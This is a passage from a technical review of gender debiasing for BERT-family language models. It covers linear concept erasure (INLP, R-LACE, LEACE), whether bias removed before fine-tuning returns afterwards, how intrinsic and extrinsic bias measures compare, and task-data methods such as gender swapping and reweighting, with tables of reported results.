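INLP removes whatever direction the current classifier uses. R-LACE looks for the projection that leaves even the best linear classifier with a high loss. The set of possible projections is hard to search, so R-LACE searches a larger, smoother set that also includes blends of projections, then converts the result into an ordinary projection.

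The table shows the results on BERT's biography vectors. A gender classifier that always guessed the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate. The TPR gap is the root mean square over occupations.

| Version of BERT | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 |
| Frozen, INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 |
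| Frozen, R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 |
| Fine-tuned | 96.9 | 85.1 | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 100 directions | 53.0 | 85.0 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6 | 85.1 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned with a linear adversary | 99.2 | 84.9 | 0.124 |

In frozen BERT, R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers by removing one direction, with little effect on occupation accuracy. INLP had to remove about 100 directions, and accuracy fell by seven points. After fine-tuning, both methods again hid gender almost completely, but the TPR gap changed by less than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.01).

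LEACE reaches the same goal with a formula instead of a search. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear predictors can't do better than a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same for every group. With two genders, let δ be the difference between the average vectors for women and men, μ the average of all vectors, and Σ⁺ the (pseudo)inverse of their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The formula then reduces to

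*r*(*x*) = *x* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(*x* − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ].

The two group averages differ by δ before the change. The formula subtracts δ · (δᵀΣ⁺δ) / (δᵀΣ⁺δ) = δ from that difference, leaving 0. Many other formulas would also make the averages equal, but this one changes the vectors the least, measured by average squared distance. This method ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average score for women is its score for the average of women's vectors. If men's vectors have the same average, their average score is the same too. The guarantee covers every convex loss, including those developers normally use to train linear classifiers.

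The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose a vector is a single number, which is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both men and women, so a trained linear classifier makes the same guess for everyone. But a rule that checks whether the number is 0 identifies everyone's gender correctly. This also happens with real vectors. After R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers in older word vectors, a small neural network still recovered it with over 90% accuracy.

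The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the averages. New biographies will have slightly different ones.

To counter nonlinear predictors, *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to detect the attribute, then uses the network's gradients to move each vector towards the network's decision boundary. It repeats the process with new networks. This approach has no proof comparable to LEACE's, and *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear predictor will generally damage the vectors unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

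### Hidden gender and unequal predictions

LEACE's results on the biographies show how little a guarantee about gender can say about fairness. With the vectors from frozen BERT, LEACE lowered the TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the changed vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, although the vectors were the same and gender was still hidden from linear predictors. Refitting thus undid about two thirds of the improvement in return for 0.8 points of accuracy. (The untreated gaps in the INLP, R-LACE and LEACE experiments are 0.184, 0.145 and 0.198, so their final gaps aren't directly comparable.)

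The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose there are 100 men, of whom 80 are surgeons and 20 are nurses, and 100 women, of whom 20 are surgeons and 80 are nurses. A perfect classifier labels 80 men and 20 women as surgeons. It has no TPR gap, but its labels reveal a lot about gender. If the vectors contained no trace of gender, the labels couldn't reveal it either, so the classifier would have to label the same share of men and women as surgeons.

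If the classifier labels 50 men and 50 women as surgeons with as few errors as possible, it correctly labels all 20 female surgeons but only 50 of the 80 male surgeons (62.5%). Among nurses, it correctly labels all 20 men but only 62.5% of the women. Hiding gender has created a gap of 37.5 percentage points between men and women in both occupations.

A better classifier can't avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier labels a share *t* of surgeons and a share *f* of nurses as surgeons, and that both shares are the same for men and women. It then labels 0.8*t* + 0.2*f* of the men and 0.2*t* + 0.8*f* of the women as surgeons. These are equal only if *t* = *f*, which means that the classifier can't tell surgeons from nurses.

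In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, Haijun He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when a binary task and a binary attribute are linked, no linear method can hide the attribute from linear predictors both in the whole dataset and within each task class, unless it also removes all linear information about the task. (Haijun He is not the He of MABEL.) LEACE hides gender in the whole dataset but can leave it readable within an occupation, and the TPR gap compares women and men in the same occupation.

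LEACE equalises only the average scores, so it doesn't force the labels to be independent of gender as in the example. This is probably why the old pattern weakened on the biographies instead of reversing. Before refitting, the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392, so women still tended to do worse in occupations where they were rare.

Having equal numbers of men and women in every occupation wouldn't solve the problem completely. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, with such balanced data, hiding the attribute guarantees equal true positive rates. But they prove only that the sum of two rates is the same for both groups, then wrongly infer that each rate is the same. Suppose the vector is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses, and 0 for male surgeons and female nurses. If the four groups are equally large, gender cannot be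 predicted from the vector. Yet a classifier that labels every 1 a surgeon recognises all the female surgeons and none of the male ones.

Han and colleagues found the same mismatch for race. INLP lowered the accuracy of predicting race from the hidden layer to 66.6%, compared with 84.5% for dissimilar adversaries. But INLP left a TPR gap of 25.1 points, three times as large as the gap with dissimilar adversaries.

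Hiding gender among people in the same occupation is a better way to equalise true positive rates. If the vectors of female and male surgeons have the same distribution, any classifier will recognise them as surgeons at the same rate. Ravfogel and colleagues moved towards this with INLP in 2020. For the biographies, they trained each gender classifier on one randomly chosen occupation, so that the projection would remove gender differences within occupations.

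Haijun He and colleagues adapted LEACE in the same way. Their method, TC-LEACE, removes the difference between the groups' average vectors within each task class and leaves the difference that comes from the task. They tested it on images rather than text. On one chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat the condition. A tube was visible in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung, but in only 170 of the other 16,041. LEACE lowered diagnostic accuracy but left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as with LEACE.

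Applying TC-LEACE to the biographies would require estimating a separate gender difference for each of the 28 occupations, some of which have few members of one gender. TC-LEACE would also need occupation labels, which would make it task-aware.

### Who supplies the gender labels?

Adversarial training needs a gender label for every training example. INLP, R-LACE and LEACE need labels to find the directions to remove, but a developer can then apply the projection to new biographies without knowing anyone's gender. The labels for the biographies came from their pronouns. A job application written in the first person might have no gendered pronouns, so the developer would have to ask applicants their gender or guess. INLP can also use sentences labelled with a word list, as Meade and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

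The experiments here treat gender as binary, but LEACE works with any number of groups and would remove at most two directions for three genders. The difficulty is finding enough correctly labelled texts about non-binary people to estimate their average vector.

*BLIND* aims to reduce bias without demographic labels, which would remove this obstacle from training. But calculating a TPR gap still requires gender labels for the test data, so a developer with no labels could not verify that the method had worked.

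### An adversary before the task

Adversarial training is usually task-aware, but it doesn't have to be. Jin and colleagues, for instance, used it on one task to prepare a model for another. In *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023) attached the adversary to BERT's original task of predicting hidden words. The encoder learned to predict these words while making it hard for the adversary to tell whether a biography was about a man or a woman. The researchers then discarded the adversary and used BERT as usual.

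They continued pretraining BERT-base on up to 7.1 million words of biographies and changed only the last layers. This took 18 hours on a single graphics card. The debiasing used the biographies' gender labels but not their occupation labels. A control model had the same extra pretraining without an adversary, which separates the effect of the adversary from that of the new text.

Ernst and colleagues compared the tone of the models' sentence completions about real women and men. The *z*-scores in the table measure how clearly the two groups of texts differ, with 1.96 as the usual threshold for significance. "Regard" is the attitude expressed towards the person, while "sentiment" is the overall tone of the text. Perplexity measures fluency. Lower is better in every column.

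| Model | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.81 | 5.43 | 1.43 | 4.20 | 14.07 |
| Control | 3.30 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 4.34 | 9.72 |
| Adversary, λ = 1 | 0.95 | 3.02 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 9.78 |
| Adversary, λ = 3 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 9.96 |

Both adversarial models did better than the control on negative sentiment and positive regard, with almost no loss of fluency. On the other two measures, the model with λ = 1 did slightly worse than the control. Much of the improvement in positive sentiment over the original BERT therefore comes from the extra pretraining. Ernst and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so a newly trained probe might still find gender in the vectors.

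When the models were fine-tuned to predict occupations, the adversarial ones had smaller TPR gaps than the original BERT and the control, but lower accuracy. Part of that loss came from freezing more of BERT's layers during fine-tuning to protect the debiasing. A simpler, task-aware method, which balanced the training data by leaving out some examples, gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness of the methods compared.

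## Does bias removed before fine-tuning stay removed?

A laboratory that debiases BERT once for everyone assumes that classifiers built on a fairer model will be fairer too. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the idea behind this assumption in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They call it the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into classifiers fine-tuned from it, where they can cause harm in a particular task. If little bias carries over, debiasing the pretrained model won't make the classifiers much fairer, and developers will have to debias each one separately.

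Fine-tuning can also make a debiased model relearn a stereotype. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, and men are 80% of the surgeons and 20% of the nurses. A debiased model that ignores pronouns gives *surgeon* a probability of 0.5 for a biography that otherwise fits both occupations equally well. After "he", the probability that minimises the loss is 0.8, and using the pronoun lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500. Training therefore favours the association even if debiasing had removed it. If the labels had no connection with gender, using the pronoun would not lower the loss, so the amount of relearning probably depends on the task.

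### Models that resisted relearning

Webster and colleagues tracked how the public BERT-large and their dropout and CDA versions relearned gender bias on STS-B, the dataset of sentence pairs behind their STS-bias test. They first kept each model frozen, so that it supplied fixed vectors to the output layer, and then fine-tuned all the layers. Accuracy and the correlation between gender and occupation both started low and mostly rose together. The correlation stayed lower in the two treated models than in the public one, so fine-tuning brought some bias back, but the treatments partly limited its return.

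Webster and colleagues then froze more and more of BERT-large's 24 layers, from none to all but the last, and fine-tuned the rest. They left out ALBERT because its layers share their weights. The CDA model had the lowest correlations and was as accurate as the public model throughout. The dropout model lost accuracy when most of its layers were frozen, which suggests that dropout had removed some useful features. But with 16 layers frozen, its correlation was lower and its accuracy was still good. Developers who download a debiased BERT could therefore try freezing part of it.

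Jin and colleagues tested whether debiasing a model on one labelled task reduces bias on the next. They debiased RoBERTa-base on the first task, then fine-tuned it normally on the final task. Their approach lies between task-agnostic and task-aware debiasing. It uses labelled task data, and gender labels for adversarial training, but requires no debiasing or gender labels for the final task.

Training on the first task can change the bias in the final task, so the experiment also included a model that had the same two rounds of training without debiasing. The table shows the gender results, with the average TPR gap for biographies and the WinoBias F1 gap for coreference.

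| First task → final task | Final task only | Both tasks, no debiasing | Debiasing on the first task | Debiasing on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the biographies → the other half | 13.83 | 12.59 | 11.99 | 9.61 |
| Biographies → coreference | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 | – |

When both tasks used biographies, the gap fell by 1.84 points, but two thirds of that came from the extra training alone. Debiasing contributed 0.60 points, barely more than the standard deviation between runs (0.5). Adversarial training on the final task reduced the gap by 4.22 points.

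Training on the biographies before coreference increased the bias. Debiasing removed about half of that increase, but the model was still more biased than RoBERTa fine-tuned directly on coreference. Jin and colleagues also debiased a model on the biographies and two other datasets together, which gave a gap of 8.67. One variant reached 4.93, but only in a single run, because the other five of its six runs failed.

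Their evidence that debiasing transfers comes more from hate speech than from gender. On test sentences that mention groups such as Muslims, a hate speech classifier for posts from the social network Gab scored 20.0 for unequal false positives. Training first on posts from another forum lowered the score to 14.0, and debiasing during that first training lowered it further to 12.2. Debiasing directly on the Gab posts lowered it to 4.2.

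Jin and colleagues examined gradients to find the reason. Explanation regularisation had reduced both the hate speech model's reliance on group names and the gradient of that reliance, so early fine-tuning was unlikely to change the reliance much. They didn't repeat this analysis on their gender models.

Freezing also worked less consistently for them than for Webster and colleagues. With the whole encoder frozen, the Gab classifier's score for unequal false positives improved from 12.2 to 7.8. When transferring from Gab to the other forum instead, freezing increased the difference in false positives on the forum's own posts from 18.0 to 25.0. Accuracy fell in both cases. They suggest that a frozen encoder has less capacity to fit the new task, so it tends to rely on simple, misleading clues.

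### Changing the model without changing the classifier

Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa-base before fine-tuning and checked whether this changed the resulting classifiers. One classifier predicted occupations from biographies with the pronouns removed, and the other detected toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They measured intrinsic gender bias with the log probability score of Kurita and colleagues. They measured extrinsic bias by dividing the true positive rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

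Sent-Debias reduced intrinsic bias as intended when applied at many strengths, up to 50 times the standard one. After fine-tuning, however, the classifier's chance of recognising a surgeon was still about 1.3 times as high for men as for women at every strength.

In a harsher test, they skipped pretraining and started from random weights. Across occupations, the network's intrinsic scores had almost no correlation with those of the pretrained model (−0.08). After fine-tuning, the patterns of bias in the classifiers with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93. The plotted gaps were also about as wide as before, which the correlation alone could not show because it ignores their size. The biographies alone can evidently produce most of this bias, as the similar gaps for BERT and simple word counts had suggested. Accuracy was 80.4% without pretraining and 86.3% with it.

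Steed and colleagues also asked what best predicts the bias of a finished classifier. Leaving out adjustments for the model version and the test sentence, their regression was

log(TPR for women / TPR for men) = β₀ + β₁ × intrinsic score + β₂ × share of women in the occupation.

For the untreated RoBERTa, the intrinsic score alone explained 3% of the variation, and adding the share of women raised this to 50%. Across all the pretrained versions, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio. A 0.3 reduction in the intrinsic score, the amount debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio.

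The regression can't fully separate the effects of the pretraining text from those of the biographies, because an occupation with few women in one probably also has few in the other. The experiments that change the model directly are better evidence.

Balancing the biographies didn't help either. Steed and colleagues dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and the pattern of bias hardly changed (it had a correlation of 0.94 with the original). So the share of women in an occupation predicts the bias but isn't enough to cause it. As with gender swapping, differences in how the biographies describe men's and women's work may remain.

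The toxicity task gives some support to the bias transfer hypothesis. Classifiers are more likely to flag harmless comments as toxic when they mention certain groups, such as gay people. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of these groups from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained classifier kept almost the same pattern of false alarms (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), while the classifier without pretraining lost it (0.09). Pretrained associations can therefore survive fine-tuning when the task data contains nothing to replace them. Similarly, Jentzsch and Turan's film review classifiers reacted to gender words that their fine-tuning data didn't contain.

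Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the work with BERT-base and again found that altering the pretrained model had little effect. But they altered it only by adding noise to the word vectors or by skipping pretraining. Neither is a debiasing method, so the experiment doesn't show that debiasing BERT before fine-tuning is useless, although the title implies that it is.

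Baksi and colleagues mainly add evidence about the task data. Removing pronouns and balancing the sexes did not remove the bias, so they searched for other words whose BERT vectors were close to those of *he* and *she*. Removing the 75 closest words reduced the bias in every occupation. A network without pretraining had almost no bias when trained on the same reduced biographies. Pretraining therefore seems to contribute to the remaining bias, either because BERT has already learned stereotypes or because it is better at detecting the remaining gender clues.

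### Seven models, three methods and six measures

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki ran the broadest of these tests in *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022). They took seven models (four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and ALBERT-base) and debiased each one separately with Context-Debias, CDA and dropout, by training it further on news commentary. Including the originals, this gave them 28 models.

The intrinsic measures were the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores and a newer one, AULA. AULA shows the model the whole sentence, because hiding words removes context, and averages the log probabilities of its tokens, giving more weight to tokens that receive more attention. The extrinsic measures were the TPR gap on the biographies, STS-bias, and a version of Bias-NLI that measures the difference in how often the model correctly answers "neutral" for sentences about women and for sentences about men.

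All three debiasing methods reduced bias on the intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning, nearly all the debiased models had less STS-bias than the originals, but bias on the biographies and inference tasks often increased. For example, Context-Debias reduced bias in uncased BERT-base on every intrinsic measure but increased it on every extrinsic one.

Kaneko and colleagues then followed uncased BERT-base and RoBERTa-large through 5,500 steps of fine-tuning. Bias rose on all three tasks, in both the debiased and the original models. On the biographies and inference tasks, some debiased models were more biased than the originals even early in training. Relearning alone can't easily explain this, since it should bring a debiased model back towards the original rather than past it. The debiasing may have damaged these models in some other way.

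They propose two sources of relearning:

- Instance-related bias is in the text itself. A sentence can express a stereotype whatever its label, and a model that learns to predict the words of such sentences will absorb it.
- Label-related bias comes from pairing a text with a label. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless as a pair of sentences, but labelling the first as entailing the second teaches the model that nurses are women.

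The paper's explanation of instance-related bias doesn't fit its experiments well. The explanation relies on the model learning to predict hidden words, but fine-tuning trained the models to predict labels. Text can still affect a classifier through its labels, but that effect belongs to the second source of bias. The experiments didn't test the two sources separately, for example by shuffling the labels.

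As evidence of bias in the text, Kaneko and colleagues counted masculine and feminine words in the three training sets.

| Training set | Examples | Feminine words | Masculine words | Masculine per feminine word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 5,700 | 1,304 | 2,126 | 1.63 |
| Biographies | 251,000 | 20,720 | 35,412 | 1.71 |
| MNLI | 392,700 | 55,588 | 139,575 | 2.51 |

Ranking the three datasets by imbalance gives the same order as ranking them by how many models became more biased, but that would happen by chance one time in six. STS-B and the biographies also have almost the same imbalance, so imbalance can't easily explain why debiasing worked on one and not the other. The counts for the biographies come to less than one gender word for every four texts, so they must leave out most of the pronouns.

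### Do intrinsic scores predict the bias of a classifier?

If intrinsic bias scores predicted bias in applications, a developer could choose between debiased models without fine-tuning any of them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on older systems with one fixed vector per word. They made the vectors more or less biased, measured the bias of each set with WEAT, and used the sets to train hundreds of English and Spanish models for coreference resolution and hate speech detection.

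No correlation held across all the tasks and conditions. The clearest was for English coreference, where word2vec vectors gave a moderate positive correlation but fastText vectors gave none. FastText builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word, so changing one word affects others that share its fragments. BERT and ALBERT also split words into pieces, which is a reason to expect similar trouble. For hate speech in Spanish, there was no positive correlation between WEAT and gender bias.

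Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the vectors frozen while training these systems, so training couldn't add bias back to them. WEAT still didn't predict how biased the systems were. Either the networks on top learned bias from the task data, or WEAT measured the wrong associations.

Some evidence from coreference supports the second explanation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the extrinsic tests, so that both measures covered the same bias. The correlations with WinoBias became moderate to high, while those for hate speech remained weak or absent. Even when WEAT was 0, which indicates no intrinsic bias, the system still had a WinoBias gap of about 0.1 in F1.

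Results for newer models also depend on what the intrinsic test contains. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when both used the same dataset. The correlation nearly disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure used WinoBias instead. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on the biographies and found strong correlations with some intrinsic measures, including a variant of WEAT, but weaker ones with CrowS-Pairs, though five models are too few to be conclusive.

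Kaneko and colleagues had 28 models, and they compared rankings using Kendall's τ. With 28 models there are 378 possible pairs. If two measures agree on which model is more biased in *C* pairs and disagree in *D*, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / 378.

A τ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives τ with the intrinsic scores taken before and after fine-tuning.

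| Extrinsic measure | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| STS-bias | 0.53 / 0.38 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

Only the two figures for StereoSet with STS-bias and the 0.30 for AULA with inference are statistically significant. The highest τ, 0.53, means the two measures agree on about 77% of model pairs. For the biographies, the intrinsic scores taken before fine-tuning would have been no better than chance at picking the fairer of two models, and two of the three would have been slightly worse.

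Agreement (τ) improved after fine-tuning in only three of the nine cases, even though the intrinsic scores could then also pick up bias from the task data. The intrinsic scores after fine-tuning are hard to interpret, because fine-tuning for a task doesn't maintain the part of the model that predicts words, which all three intrinsic measures need.

Fine-tuning also changes intrinsic scores by itself. Liang and colleagues found that, without any debiasing, BERT's effect size on one gender test fell from 0.542 to −0.033 after fine-tuning on film reviews and to 0.288 after fine-tuning on grammatical judgements. On a test for religious bias, it rose from 0.035 to 1.200 after the film reviews and to 0.243 after the grammatical judgements. A low intrinsic score in a fine-tuned classifier therefore doesn't prove that earlier debiasing lasted.

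### How far the studies really disagree

The studies conflict much less when they are compared on a single task. On STS-B, Webster and colleagues and Kaneko and colleagues both found less bias in treated models after fine-tuning. On the biographies, neither group found a general improvement, and neither did Steed and colleagues with Sent-Debias or He and colleagues with MABEL. Jin and colleagues measured a small benefit from debiasing on other biographies with gender labels. Ernst and colleagues did reduce the gap, but they also debiased on biographies with gender labels and froze more layers during fine-tuning.

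Kaneko and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains the contrast between tasks. MNLI has 69 times as many examples as STS-B and the biographies have 44 times as many, so fine-tuning on them takes longer and may undo more of the debiasing. This is plausible, but their training curves are evidence against it being the main cause. The models were trained for 5,500 steps on each task, which at the batch sizes used covers STS-B at least 15 times and MNLI less than once. Some debiased models were already doing worse than the originals on the larger tasks when they had seen only a fraction of the data.

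A better explanation for the biographies may be that their labels correlate with gender. Knowing that a text is about a man helps a model predict *surgeon*, but it seldom helps the model rate the similarity of two sentences. This would also fit the coreference results, where MABEL kept much of its advantage on WinoBias after fine-tuning on ordinary coreference data, in which the correct answer usually depends on the text rather than on a stereotype. None of these studies fine-tuned the same treated model on small and large samples of a single task, which would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the labels.

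The choice of model explains little of the disagreement. Jin et al. and Steed et al. both used RoBERTa-base but reached different conclusions, while Baksi et al. got similar results with BERT-base to those Steed et al. got with RoBERTa. Kaneko et al. fairly criticize Jin et al. for testing only one model, but wrongly attribute to them the view that fine-tuning doesn't affect debiased models. Jin et al. claimed only that the effect of debiasing is partly preserved.

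The best evidence for ALBERT still comes from Webster and colleagues. After full fine-tuning, their CDA version of the model had a much lower STS correlation but showed no improvement on the biographies, the same pattern as for BERT.

The choice of measure matters most for natural language inference. Kaneko and colleagues often found more bias there, while He and colleagues found that Context-Debias raised BERT's net neutral score. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Suppose an untreated model correctly answers neutral for 80% of sentences about women and 80% of those about men, and a treated model does so for 95% and 90%. He and colleagues' measure would show an improvement because the treated model makes fewer stereotyped inferences about both, while Kaneko and colleagues' would show more bias because the difference between women and men has grown from 0 to 5 points.

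Recent work on larger text-generating models gives more support to the bias transfer hypothesis. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared pretrained models with the same models prompted to do a task through written instructions or a few examples. For gender, the two sets of bias scores were strongly correlated on coreference and question answering, even when the researchers changed how stereotypical the examples were. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can't learn from thousands of labelled texts as it would in fine-tuning. Strong transfer under prompting is therefore compatible with weak transfer in a fine-tuned BERT.

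*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning can't change biases from pretraining, so debiasing the base model once would be enough. The researchers computed debiasing weights for the base versions of Llama and Mistral, then loaded them into versions that had already been trained to follow instructions. Bias fell substantially in both. But because they debiased these models after fine-tuning, the result doesn't show that debiasing beforehand would last.

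The outcome may also depend on how much of the model fine-tuning is allowed to change. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned the original BERT on WinoBias sentences, training either the full model or only small added adapters. On the sentences that require world knowledge, the adapters left a gap of 0.51 points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped cases, much smaller than the gap after full fine-tuning. With GPT-2, however, the adapters left slightly more bias than full fine-tuning did.

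Some papers that propose debiasing methods still don't measure bias after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues' CDA models had almost no measured preference between *he* and *she*. They debiased each model ten times and fine-tuned every version on film reviews, but compared only the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

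## On the same task, which approach leaves less bias?

Task-agnostic and task-aware methods are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different models, data and training. Tokpo and colleagues tested both kinds together on BERT-large and ALBERT-large. Editing the task's data reduced the gap in true positive rate between genders more than debiasing the pretrained model did, but even the best combination left most of the gap.

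### Twelve classifiers from each model

Tokpo and colleagues started with four versions of each model: the original, the CDA version that Webster and colleagues had pretrained, and versions treated with Context-Debias and Sent-Debias. They fine-tuned each version on the original task data, on scrubbed data and on gender-swapped data. Of the 12 resulting classifiers for each model, three use only task-agnostic debiasing, two use only task-aware debiasing, six use both, and one uses neither.

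One task was to predict occupations from the biographies, using only the seven occupations with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. The other was to detect toxic comments in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the gender of the people they are about. Each experiment was repeated on ten different splits into training and test data. The table gives the TPR gaps on the biographies.

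| Pretrained model | BERT, original data | BERT, scrubbed | BERT, swapped | ALBERT, original data | ALBERT, scrubbed | ALBERT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.127 | 0.121 |
| CDA | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| Context-Debias | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.116 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.117 |

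On the original biographies, no task-agnostic method changed the gap by more than 0.007, and half of the changes widened it. Swapping the task data lowered the gap by 0.011 to 0.028 for all eight pretrained models, and scrubbing lowered it for seven. CDA at both stages gave the smallest gap for both BERT and ALBERT.

The improvement from the task data is small next to the error margins, though Tokpo and colleagues call it significant. BERT's gap was 0.135 ± 0.03 on the original biographies and 0.122 ± 0.02 on the swapped ones. The better evidence is that swapping helped in all eight comparisons, although they use the same biographies and so aren't independent.

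They also measured counterfactual fairness, the average change in the predicted probability after a gender swap. Lower is better.

| Pretrained model | BERT, original data | BERT, scrubbed | BERT, swapped | ALBERT, original data | ALBERT, scrubbed | ALBERT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| CDA | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
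| Context-Debias | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With the original BERT, swapping the task data made predictions 84% less sensitive to the listed gender words but reduced the TPR gap by only 10%. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between women's and men's biographies. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) likewise found that a word-count classifier still had a TPR gap in most occupations after they set the weights of all explicit gender words to 0.

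Sent-Debias was the only task-agnostic method that clearly improved counterfactual fairness by itself. The measure suits Sent-Debias because the method removes the effect of gender words from the text's vector just before the output layer. However, its TPR gaps on the original biographies were no smaller than those of the other methods.

Debiasing the pretrained model did help after gender words were scrubbed from the training biographies. The original BERT was still sensitive to gender words in the test biographies (0.033), but the CDA model was less so (0.014). A fairer pretrained model therefore seems to matter more when the task data leaves pretrained associations in place.

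### Fewer clear winners on toxic comments

On Jigsaw, the TPR gap is the difference between how often the classifier recognises toxic comments about women and about men. Swapping reduced it from 0.044 to 0.027 for BERT and from 0.077 to 0.037 for ALBERT. CDA pretraining alone gave gaps of 0.055 and 0.078, and Sent-Debias alone gave 0.074 and 0.102. CDA at both stages, the best combination on the biographies, gave 0.026 and 0.042, about the same as swapping alone.

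The smallest TPR gaps on Jigsaw are misleading. The gap was 0.014 for BERT with Context-Debias and scrubbed comments, and 0.011 for ALBERT with Sent-Debias and scrubbed comments. But their average accuracy on comments about women was about 70%, compared with 90% for BERT with no debiasing, and it varied widely between runs. Some runs probably failed and gave nearly every comment the same label. A classifier that gives every comment the same label has no TPR gap, because it recognises either all the toxic comments or none of them, whichever gender they are about.

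The methods rank differently again when bias is measured by false alarms. The gender gap in how often BERT wrongly labelled harmless comments as toxic fell from 0.118 to 0.065 with swapping and to 0.038 with CDA at both stages. For ALBERT, swapping alone reduced the gap more than CDA at both stages did, from 0.115 to 0.029 compared with 0.038.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Chen and colleagues compared a wider range of task-aware methods on BERT-base and ALBERT-large, using all 28 occupations. Besides swapping, they tried undersampling (leaving out biographies of the more common gender in each occupation) and reweighting, which keeps every biography but changes how much it counts in training. The usual weight for a person of gender *g* in occupation *y* is

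weight(*g*, *y*) = *P*(*g*) × *P*(*y*) / *P*(*g*, *y*) = share of *g* in all biographies / share of *g* in occupation *y*.

Suppose 46% of all the biographies are about women, but only 14 of the 100 surgeons are women. Each woman surgeon gets a weight of 0.46 / 0.14 = 3.3, and each man gets 0.54 / 0.86 = 0.63. The weighted share of women among surgeons is then 46%, the same as in every other occupation.

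Unlike swapping, reweighting also affects words that are only correlated with gender. In the earlier example, seven of the 14 female surgeons and nine of the 86 male surgeons mention breast surgery. Swapping left the share of surgeons' biographies that mention it at 16%. The weights above raise that share to (7 × 3.3 + 9 × 0.63) / 100 = 29%, so the classifier learns to treat breast surgery as stronger evidence for *surgeon*.

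The table gives root-mean-square gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The counterfactual gap is the change in the true positive rate after swapping the gender words in the same biographies. Chen and colleagues tested CDA pretraining only on ALBERT, using the model from Webster and colleagues.

| Method | ALBERT, TPR gap | ALBERT, counterfactual gap | BERT, TPR gap | BERT, counterfactual gap |
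|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 7.85 | 2.57 | 7.47 | 1.46 |
| CDA in pretraining | 8.35 | 2.85 | – | – |
| Swapped task data | 7.27 | 0.21 | 6.49 | 0.14 |
| CDA in pretraining and swapped task data | 7.56 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Undersampling | 5.60 | 0.53 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 4.27 | 0.39 | 4.63 | 0.38 |
| Reweighting and swapped task data | 4.30 | 0.14 | 4.60 | 0.15 |

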